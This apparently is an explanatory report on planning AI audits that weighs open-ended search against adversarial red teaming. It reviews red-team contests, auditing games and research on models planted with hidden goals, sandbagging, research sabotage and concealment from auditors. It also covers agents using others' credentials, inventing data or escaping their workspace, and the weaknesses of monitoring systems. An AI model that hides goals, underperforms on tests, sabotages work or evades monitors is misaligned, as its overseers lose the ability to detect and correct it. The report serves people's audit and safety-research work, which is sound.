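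Clients often forget to pay for auditors to verify fixes. In a pilot review in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the problems in its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well be right, but outside readers have only its word for it, and an independent audit is supposed to give them better evidence than that.

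### Experts and crowds

Domain experts are a good fit when the target requires special knowledge. The CAISI team combined specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, and its attack on ChatGPT Agent needed both. The team also had early access to the product, which helped it understand the system's structure before attacking the released version. But experts are scarce and expensive, and a team drawn from one field, such as biology, will probably find mostly problems in that field.

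A crowd brings more attackers with more varied habits. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early large example. Hired crowd workers wrote nearly 39,000 attacks on the company's models and rated their own success. Crowds suit failures that an ordinary person can recognise, such as abusive language. They are less suitable if judging an attack's success requires specialist knowledge, such as chemistry, or if the system is too confidential to show to strangers.

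### Prize contests

A contest pays a crowd of attackers for results. In Gray Swan's contest, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents in 44 simulated situations, without knowing which of 22 models each agent ran on. The organisers had written the goals and success criteria in advance. They offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model.

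Prizes encourage contestants to reuse an attack that works on the next target. The organisers found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across many behaviours and models, so the 62,000 successes represent far fewer than 62,000 separate flaws. Practice also distorts comparisons between models. The organisers warn that adding OpenAI's o3 late may have inflated its failure rate.

In OpenAI's August 2025 contest, by contrast, contestants attacked the model as opponents would but chose what to look for. OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unidentified vulnerabilities in its two new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. (Infosecurity Magazine names only the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, as the target.) It suggested broad areas such as deception, hidden motives, and deliberate underperformance on tests. The contest thus combined an adversarial method with an open-ended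 target. Judges had to assess novelty and importance, which no written definition can fully settle in advance, and a contest like this can't produce a meaningful success rate.

Jen Weedon, a specialist in online safety, noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025) that it was unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. Contestants seeking the prize for novelty could therefore hardly tell what was new. Retesting is also limited here, because OpenAI can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and a fix reaches only those who install a later version.

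The number of participants is a poor measure of effort because many people sign up for a contest and never submit anything. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a machine-learning centre in Munich, mentions over 5,900 participants but places the centre's team in the top 20 of "600+".

### AI agents as attackers

AI agents can make more attempts than any crowd, at any hour, and they keep complete logs if the auditor sets them up to do so. OpenAI uses them in what it calls adversarial auditing, which revealed models using other people's credentials and inventing data. According to HeadTopics, the method aims to find problems that rarely appear in normal use or in fixed tests. It combines the two briefs, because the agents attack but look for misbehaviour in general.

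OpenAI also gives AI attackers much narrower targets. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. These targets are close to the coding agent's red-team brief, and success is just as easy to define.

The method can't show how often misbehaviour happens in real use, and OpenAI admits other limits too. It says that the reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for trusting a more capable one, and that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. OpenAI makes the second point about its fixed tests, but it presumably also applies to scenes that an AI attacker invents. An auditor who reruns last year's attacks on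 this year's model therefore can't treat a clean result as strong evidence. If today's strongest models try to escape and fail, that also doesn't prove the barrier will hold against their successors.

### The charge of theatre

Critics have complained for years that red teaming can be done for show. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and the research literature. They accept that red teaming is a useful broad idea and that companies may use it effectively in private. But they object to presenting it as a cure for every risk, which they think comes close to "security theater". They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

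Vague goals are part of the problem. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and attendance at three public events, and finds that most exercises follow the same steps: the organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test later models. These steps don't specify who decides what is undesirable. The public also encounters the system only after the company has built it, when it is too late to change the larger choices.

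Weedon asked OpenAI to explain which risks it chooses to fix and why, and whether red-team results lead to changes or only to documents. Without that explanation, she wrote, outsiders can't distinguish real safety work from "accountability theater". Developers also tend to choose their own testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company inviting outside experts. These experts may be excellent, but the company can stop inviting any who embarrass it.

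A good contract can deal with most of this by stating the target, letting the client choose the testers, and requiring the developer to answer every finding in writing by a fixed date. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current practice for concentrating on technical weaknesses in models, although red teaming began as a way to challenge whole plans. A contract does less about this problem, because a test with one technical target will always be narrow. A client who wants to know whether managers ignore warnings should commission an open-ended search.

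The best defence of red teaming is that a demonstrated failure is hard to dispute. Chouldechova and colleagues strongly criticise success rates, but they exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" and does not claim to measure anything. If a tester gets the coding agent to write a file outside its folder, and a second person can repeat it from the log, the developer can no longer claim that it is impossible. The developer can still argue that the attack is unlikely or the harm small, but those are narrower arguments. A report that the red team found nothing is easier to dispute, because a lazy test can produce the same result as a thorough one. The charge that red teaming is theatre is most convincing in these cases.

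### Signs of a bad test

The client should ask who proposed the target. A developer that has spent a year sealing the coding agent's workspace will be more willing to have the auditor attack that seal than the screen where tired customers click "approve". The client should also be suspicious of a target that the developer's own staff have attacked many times without success, unless the auditor has a stronger method or better access. The list of past incidents is a better source of targets.

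The definition of success may also change after the results come in. For example, if "a file outside the project folder" becomes "a file outside the project folder that contains customer data", three successes may no longer count. Testers can also cheat by counting near misses as successes. Comparing the dated brief with the final report will catch both changes, provided the client kept the original brief. If the first definition was bad, the report should give the result under both definitions.

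The most common mistake may be making too few attempts. If 50 attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. At that rate, an opponent who also made 50 attempts would get in about 95% of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the upper limit falls to about 1%, which is still too high to be reassuring if the opponent can automate the attack and try 10,000 times.

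## Which approach finds more failures

A fair comparison would test both briefs on the same system, with the same hours and access. The organisers would also need to know the flaws in advance to calculate each audit's recall, the share of the flaws present that it finds. Researchers could plant a dozen flaws in the coding agent, recruit forty auditors of similar skill, and randomly assign twenty to look for anything important and twenty to attack a stated target.

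The choice of target could decide the result. Red-team testers who are given a planted flaw as their target already know part of what they are looking for, while those given any other target may find nothing that counts, however well they work. Someone who doesn't know what the researchers planted would have to choose the targets, perhaps from the dangers that developers usually ask about. The trial would also have to count false alarms, since an auditor who reports fifty suspicions will probably hit a few real flaws by luck. How to score the trial is also unsettled, because red teaming has no standard way to measure success, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025).

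Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing open-ended search with adversarial red teaming on an AI system, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. The evidence for either approach is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments designed to answer other questions.

### The nearest comparisons

The test closest in form to a direct comparison of the two approaches is a very small automated one in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026). An automated attacker tried to get an AI agent to run system commands, using general prompts for 150 seconds in one run and prompts aimed at that kind of attack for 120 seconds in another. It flagged one possible problem in the general run and two in the targeted run, but neither run produced a verified attack, so the test doesn't show which approach finds more failures. It does show why a trial must check what auditors report, as does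 another configuration in which only five of the 26 problems the attacker flagged were real attacks.

A pilot by NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, tested the same chatbots in three ways. In model testing, each chatbot received a fixed list of prompts. Red teamers tried to make the chatbot break its rules, for example by revealing how a TV series ends. Field testers used it as an ordinary customer would. NIST then scored the risk out of 10. Each row below is a different chatbot, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

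| Chatbot's task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discussing TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method produced the highest risk score for one of the three chatbots. For the meal planner, eight fixed questions about hamburgers and hot dogs, with complications such as a nut allergy, produced a higher score than red teaming, in which people tried to break the chatbot. But the overall scores combine testers' impressions with labels from expert annotators. On the annotators' labels alone, red teaming scored higher than ordinary use for all three chatbots, though the widest gap was only 3.52 to 3.06. This comparison is also rough because the labels cover partly different questions.

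None of these methods was an open-ended search. The field testers wanted a recipe or a route and weren't looking for flaws. NIST did ask its red teamers afterwards whether they had produced harmful results outside the set scenario. Any client could easily ask the same question.

The best evidence that a more detailed brief produces more of the targeted behaviour comes from *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026), which used Petri to have AI auditors test two models on coding tasks. Each auditor had a description of one behaviour to look for, such as using an unintended workaround when a task is impossible. In some runs, it also received records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark. With the records, workaround scores rose in all four combinations of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

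The records mattered less than the researchers expected. When they gave the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, which briefly describes the behaviour and how to test for it, most of the increase remained. So the auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a better description of the behaviour it was looking for, and much less from evidence about the particular model.

This doesn't settle the question, because the increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the same behaviour differently. They also found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who is wrong. Every auditor had a target, so the experiment can't show what a narrow brief causes an auditor to miss. Such measurements are also sensitive to how the auditor is set up. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, which was meant to make its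 scenes more realistic, cut the average score for workarounds from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

### Games in which the flaw is unknown

Most of the other evidence comes from auditing games, experiments in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the scoring used in its training and to keep that goal secret. Four teams investigated without knowing what the goal was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. The teams' task was close to an open-ended search, except that they knew there was something to find.

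People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it many times. Its July 2025 paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that the investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early theories. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

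Tools for studying the model's internal computations and searching its training data were key to winning this game, which supports the earlier argument that an auditor limited to queries is at a disadvantage. However, Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate the agent's ability.

Anthropic also built what it called a breadth-first red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. Despite its name, the agent had no stated target, so its result belongs with open-ended search. *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software vendor Maxim AI, claims that the investigator also identified seven of the ten. If so, the broad and deep searches tied, but the tie would not show how well attacks on a stated target work. The broad search also produced many suspicious transcripts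 that people had to review.

Anthropic gave a third agent a specific behaviour to target, and the agent built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The narrow task is probably easier, since confirming that a model has a named behaviour is much less work than working out what the behaviour is. But 88% and seven out of ten aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things.

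### What AuditBench adds

AuditBench gives a far larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. The scoring was generous, since one correct guess made the run a success.

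With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied beginnings of texts, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format. Without the helper, the same technique did no better than chat. Investigators often ignored the tool or used it badly, so access to a method alone would have achieved very little.

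How the researchers planted a flaw mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for looking inside the model helped only with some of the easier models. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier game, but that game involved a single model, and a skilled person might succeed with tools that an agent fails to use well.

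Investigators who received summaries of 50 suspicious conversations that Petri had already produced succeeded slightly less often overall than those with chat alone, at 30.9%. They were much better at spotting a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). They questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions on theories taken from Petri. A client with a list of leads should probably let the auditor search without it first and hand it over later.

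### Games in which the auditor knows what to look for

In other games, the auditor knows the kind of flaw but not where it is. Like a red team, the auditor has a stated target, but mostly has to detect the flaw rather than force the system to fail.

The UK AI Security Institute ran the most discouraging of these games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team of three or four people tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had caught one of the two sandbagging models but had also accused all three honest ones, so it had classified only one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

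The team misjudged the honest models partly because the opposing team had given them odd but harmless habits. Training on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Because one team examined so few models, the results can't reliably predict how often other teams would succeed.

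Anthropic got the opposite result in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An auditor with access to about 2,100 Petri transcripts classified all five correctly within two hours. But Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but they were buried among thousands of less serious incidents. The auditor found those conversations by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that Petri had rated as bizarre.

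Auditors in both games had to answer nearly the same question, so the type of brief can't explain the difference in results. The most likely explanation is concealment, since the Institute's opposing team had designed its models to defeat the auditors, while Anthropic's saboteurs weren't trained to hide. If concealment can change the result from one in five to five in five, a modest difference between two briefs would be hard to detect in experiments this small.

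*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with many more auditors. An expert, standing in for a future AI system that might sabotage research, carried out ten AI safety research projects honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions that reached false conclusions. Twenty-five auditors each examined one to ten projects, for 104 audits in total. They had 90 minutes per project, AI assistance, and permission to run experiments. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would be more suspicious of the sabotaged one about 59% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

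The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their opportunities. For 16 of the 33 planted flaws, every auditor who could have found the flaw missed it. Finding one major flaw doesn't mean an audit has found them all. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none of the five found either of the project's other two major flaws.

More auditors helped considerably. With half credit for a partial answer, a single human audit scored 21.9% on average. Counting only the best audit for each flaw raised the score to 33.9% with two audits and 47.0% with all three to six. These gains assume that someone can pick the correct diagnosis out of conflicting reports, which may be hard. AI auditors also found different flaws from people. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human had noticed even in part. The strongest AI auditor, Claude Fable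 5.1, scored 37.1% without being able to run experiments, although the sample is too small to be sure that it is better than the human auditors. A client who can afford more auditing would probably gain more from a second auditor who works separately than from extra hours for the first.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main limitation of auditing games is that someone has to think of a flaw to plant it. A game can test whether auditors find a flaw they didn't expect, but not whether they would find one that nobody has imagined. Shenoy and colleagues came closest to how flaws arise naturally by letting an expert choose any form of sabotage at any stage of the research, but the sabotage was still deliberate.

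Planted flaws can also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. But planted flaws can be harder to find too. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about hiding anything. A real sandbagging model might be easier to catch because it reveals its plan in its written reasoning, or harder because it adapts and resists the auditors' methods. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

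The auditors' expectations are unrealistic too. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. A real auditor isn't given such odds, and may give up sooner because there may be nothing to find. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and auditors performed as well as they did in the study, about 1.6% of the audits that raised an alarm would involve real sabotage.

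The model behind AuditBench had natural flaws of its own, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it. A game's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of recall in a real audit. It is better evidence for comparing two methods on the same models, though the ranking may change with a different kind of training.

Real cases provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's breadth-first agent also examined the Claude 4 models and found behaviours that nobody had planted, including one that the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found an unexpected motive by reading records. Both discoveries came from open-ended search, but nobody knows how many other flaws these searches missed.

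### People and machines as attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest dataset on attacks with stated targets: 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a practice site run by the company Dreadnode. The site had 30 challenges with fixed goals, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mixture of automated and manual work.

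This is largely a comparison between many attempts and few, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight. The researchers' initial classification rules added to the imbalance by labelling any session with over 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. People who can write a program to attack a model may also be more skilled. The comparison is also biased because users tend to automate only when a challenge is too hard to solve quickly by hand, as Mulla and colleagues point out.

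Manual users had a higher success rate than those who automated in five of the 30 challenges. In the most popular of these, 33% of manual users succeeded, compared with 27% of those who automated. The gap was wider in the "librarian" challenge, at 41% against 25%, but only about four people had automated it. Mulla and colleagues think people do better when a task needs creative reasoning or an understanding of complicated context. One user got a model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by pretending to play a riddle game. An automated session on another challenge took 614 attempts and succeeded with a slightly misspelled request that few people would have thought to try.

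People were also faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. This may only mean that people solved the easy challenges by hand. But they were also about 13 minutes faster on challenges that call for systematic exploration, where one would expect a machine to be faster. The paper recommends that people find a promising line of attack and machines then try the variations. This is sensible advice, but the data don't demonstrate it, because the mixed group did worse than the fully automated one.

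A later experiment had a better design because the same people worked both with and without AI help. Park, Barreto and colleagues (*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026) had 71 auditors attack shopping assistants. The AI suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. With AI help, average attack success rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

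The AI's help sometimes weakened the auditors' judgement. Some let its suggestions narrow what they tried next, much as the AuditBench investigators did with Petri's summaries. Auditors also often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes, which is another reason to have someone else grade the results.

### Experiments from other fields

Software engineers have run a similar-looking comparison between exploratory testing, where the tester decides what to try while using the program, and scripted testing, where the tester follows test cases prepared beforehand. In one experiment, 79 advanced students tested an open-source program that contained real and planted defects, spending one 90-minute session on each method. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found, or in how severe or hard to detect the defects were. A repeat with 51 students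 also found no difference in the number of defects, but exploratory testing took less preparation and led to fewer false reports.

*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) got a different result. In four experiments with 24 working practitioners and 46 students, exploratory testing found significantly more defects. The practitioners' experience may be part of the reason, since testers without a script depend on it, but students took part too.

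The lesson for AI audits is that auditors who choose their own tests seem to find no fewer failures than auditors who follow a list, and they may find more. This is a reason to be sceptical of an "open-ended" audit that consists of a long questionnaire. It is much less informative about red teaming, because a red-team tester with a fixed target can still improvise the attack. Software testing also differs from AI auditing in that ordinary programs behave more consistently than language models, so a software tester learns more from one failed test.

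Psychologists have studied whether an assigned opponent is as useful as a sincere one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions. This may apply to the parts of an audit that depend on argument, such as whether a developer's reasons for a release are sound. An auditor who really doubts those reasons may be more useful than one assigned to object. The finding applies much less to attacks on a system, because a tester who gets the coding agent out of its workspace has demonstrated a failure whether or not they sincerely doubted the system.

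### Choosing by type of flaw

Open-ended search is the better choice for finding unforeseen flaws, though the case for it rests more on logic than on experiments. A tester who sticks to one target finds other problems only by accident, and the known discoveries of unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 and in the Hugging Face records came from auditors who were free to explore. The games show that such a search is feasible, but not that it is reliable. They also suggest splitting the budget among several auditors who work separately and compare findings at the end, since both people and AI agents get stuck on their early theories.

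The evidence favours adversarial red teaming for known dangers. AI auditors given a fuller description of their target elicited more of one behaviour, Anthropic's agents did well when told which behaviour to test, and large numbers of automated attempts solved challenges that people gave up on. The sandbagging game is an important exception, because knowing what to look for didn't help much when the models had been trained to defeat the auditors. Auditors with a stated target therefore still need good methods and deep access.

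Both approaches have difficulty finding flaws that appear only under unusual conditions, such as with a particular kind of user. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how red teamers should begin to look for such flaws. An open-ended search of ordinary records can also miss them, because the necessary conditions may never have occurred in those records.

One model in AuditBench gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and the tools for looking inside the model didn't help. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator could then test that trigger, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.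 In Anthropic's sabotage game, large numbers of simulated work sessions also exposed models that committed clear sabotage in fewer than 1% of the responses tested on ordinary users' coding tasks.

The best approach to rare triggers is therefore to search for possible triggers first and then attack with each one. For the coding agent, an auditor could collect unusual users, file types and error messages from the records, ask the model to invent more, and run a separate set of trials for each. This may work less well on a model that has learned to hide its behaviour. The versions of the AuditBench model in this example had the weaker form of training against confessing, and the same kind of tool helped much less on the models that were hardest to audit.

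## Planning an audit that uses both, and reading its results

The client should start by writing down the questions the audit must answer, because each kind of question needs a different kind of evidence. "Is the coding agent safe?" is too vague, since it contains at least four narrower questions.

| Question about the coding agent | Brief | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have flaws that nobody has thought of? | Open-ended search | A list of flaws, which may be incomplete |
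| Can a hostile software package get it out of its workspace? | Adversarial red teaming | A working attack, or a log of failed attempts |
| How often does it edit a test to make it pass? | Random sampling | A rate with a margin of error |
| Did it really stay in its workspace in all 2,000 internal test sessions? | Claim verification | True, false or impossible to confirm |

Random sampling can be part of a search, but the contract should list it separately, because neither an auditor who follows leads nor a red team will measure how often problems occur in ordinary use.

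Checking a developer's claims can also take several kinds of work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes four claims about "subversion" that Apollo Research is to check at OpenAI. Subversion means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. To check whether training gave models no incentive for subversion, Apollo has to study training data. To check whether models resist it under strong red teaming, someone has to attack them. Checking that models have not attempted it during internal use requires searching records, and checking that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it requires testing the monitors on known examples.

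An auditor can't settle any of this by asking a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a working agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in the inputs it receives, the actions it can take, how its surroundings respond and how it processes information. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would find the same news in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a list of files, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. Still, giving the coding agent a real folder and a failing test takes little work, so an auditor has no good reason to rely on what it says it would do.

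### How many trials a rare failure needs

Finding rare failures takes far larger samples, by the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the coding agent leaves its workspace in one session in 10,000, so p is 0.0001. An auditor who runs 3,000 ordinary sessions has only a 26% chance of seeing this, and needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Yet if customers run 100,000 sessions a day, the agent will leave its workspace about ten times a day.

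A tester who finds conditions that raise p to one in 100 needs only about 300 trials for the same 95% chance. This is the best numerical argument for combining the two approaches, because the search suggests the conditions and the tester then creates them in every trial.

The auditor can also use the raised rate to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Suppose the agent leaves its workspace only after a package has failed to install twice, and a random sample shows two failed installations in 1% of ordinary sessions. If the tester sees three escapes in 300 trials with two failed installations, the estimated rate in ordinary use is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. This estimate is rough because, with so few escapes, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the overall rate between one in 48,000 and one in 3,500. It also covers only this route out of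 the workspace, and there may be others.

If a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives approximately ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is almost exactly 3.

The developer claims that the agent never left its workspace in 2,000 test sessions. Even if that is true and the sessions were a random sample of the kind of work customers will do, the real escape rate could be as high as 3 in 2,000, which would mean 150 escapes a day at 100,000 sessions a day.

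### Why the limit fails for chosen attacks

The same rule doesn't apply to a red-team log, so 3,000 failed attacks don't show that the success rate is below one in 1,000. The rule describes the population from which the auditor drew the trials, which for random sessions is ordinary use. In a red-team exercise, the tester devises the attacks, and an opponent may try different ones.

The attempts aren't independent either. A tester who tries 300 variations of each of ten ideas has made 3,000 attempts, but if an idea is bad, all its variations will probably fail together. The log is then closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten failures in a row leave an upper limit of 26% on the chance that this tester's next idea will work, assuming it is no better or worse than the previous ten. That limit doesn't apply to an opponent who reads about a newly published technique the following week.

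A red-team report should therefore describe the failed attempts by route and effort, and leave out any upper limit on what opponents could achieve.

### Audits that change course

Few auditors follow a fixed list of trials; most use each result to decide what to try next and whether to continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that practitioners often test only 10 to 50 cases in this way, and that ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this kind of testing. An auditor who recalculates the result after every trial and can stop at any point will eventually get a "significant" finding even if nothing is wrong.

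Their method first defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use and on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold. In their experiments the minimum share was 5%, and the threshold in the main simulation was 85%. For the coding agent, the group might be tasks with no honest solution, and the score might be the percentage of sessions in which the agent admits that it failed.

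Zhou and colleagues then set up two opposed hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's way of choosing tests will settle on failing groups within a budget of m trials and stay on them.

The auditor tests the model's hypothesis by betting against it. Say the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the agent's pass rate on some group is 60%, when the hypothesis puts it at 85% or more. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and each pass multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the pass rate is exactly 85%, the gains and losses balance on average, and if it is higher, the auditor tends to lose. So if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how the auditor picks the groups or when they stop. Five failures and five passes bring the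 stake to about 23.6, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis after ten trials.

The auditor doesn't know the right bet in advance and may need a while to find a weak group. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor adjust the bet as results come in and spread the stake over many possible starting points. The version that did both detected failures most often.

To pass the system, the auditor makes the opposite bet, that the groups under test do better than the threshold. This bet can't begin before trial m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than its false-alarm rate, because an auditor who is still learning might find the weak group on the next trial. Suppose m is 40 and the auditor bets on a pass rate of 95%. Each passed trial multiplies the stake by about 1.12 and each failed one cuts it to a third, so the stake needs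 27 passed trials in a row to reach 20, and the auditor can pass the system after 66 trials at the earliest.

A pass is evidence that this auditor's way of choosing tests did not keep finding a failing group. It is evidence that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any existing failure mode and the budget is large enough. In the main simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave a system a weakness in chemistry and had different auditors question it. Auditors who had fixed their sampling in advance frequently passed it. Those passes were mathematically correct, but a customer would probably have taken them to mean that the system worked. A quick pass can also be a sign of a weak audit. When the system was sound, better auditors kept finding its harder cases and so needed many more trials to pass it.

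The method was also tried on a real system that identifies social circumstances, such as housing, in doctors' notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which categories existed.

For the coding agent, a client could reasonably use this for weaknesses that affect a sizeable group of tasks, such as test-editing.

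The method is poorly suited to detecting rare escapes from the workspace. With a minimum share of 5%, an agent that escapes once in 10,000 sessions can pass even when the method works as designed. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, nobody knows how common each group really is, and a pass applies only to the mix of customers the auditor imagined.

### A combined plan for the coding agent

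If the client can pay for 400 hours of work, a sensible plan is to start with an open-ended search, red-team the weaknesses it suggests, and then search again with new people.

Two searchers, each working alone, spend the first 120 hours reading session records and probing the agent. They also read a random sample of the records to estimate how often flaws occur. During the same weeks, two red-team testers spend 60 hours on targets the client has chosen and note any other flaws they find. The searchers and testers don't talk to each other. This is somewhat less efficient, but the client needs two separate lists of flaws to estimate how many remain undiscovered. A referee from neither team then merges the lists and decides which entries describe the same flaw.

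The testers now receive the searchers' findings and spend 120 hours trying attacks based on them. If the searchers noticed that the agent looks for unusual workarounds when a package won't install, the testers can build a package that always fails to install, with an error message that recommends writing to a folder outside the workspace. They can also try each odd case the searchers found as a possible trigger.

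For the last 100 hours, two new people search again. They work on the version with the developer's fixes, and read the logs of the attacks as well as ordinary sessions. They don't see the earlier findings until they finish their own list. The attack logs are worth a second reading because testers watch for the result they were told to produce. A tester who is checking whether a file appeared outside the folder may not notice that the agent lied about the file in its closing summary.

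There is also practical evidence for a later search. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. During that use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access and then turned the failures into new evaluations.

If the money runs short, the client should choose what to cut based on their main worry. A client who fears unknown flaws should shorten the attacks and keep the second search. A client worried about one known danger, such as theft of customer data, should cut the second search and keep the attacks at full length.

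### Estimating what both teams missed

Capture-recapture uses two lists of flaws to estimate how many exist in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

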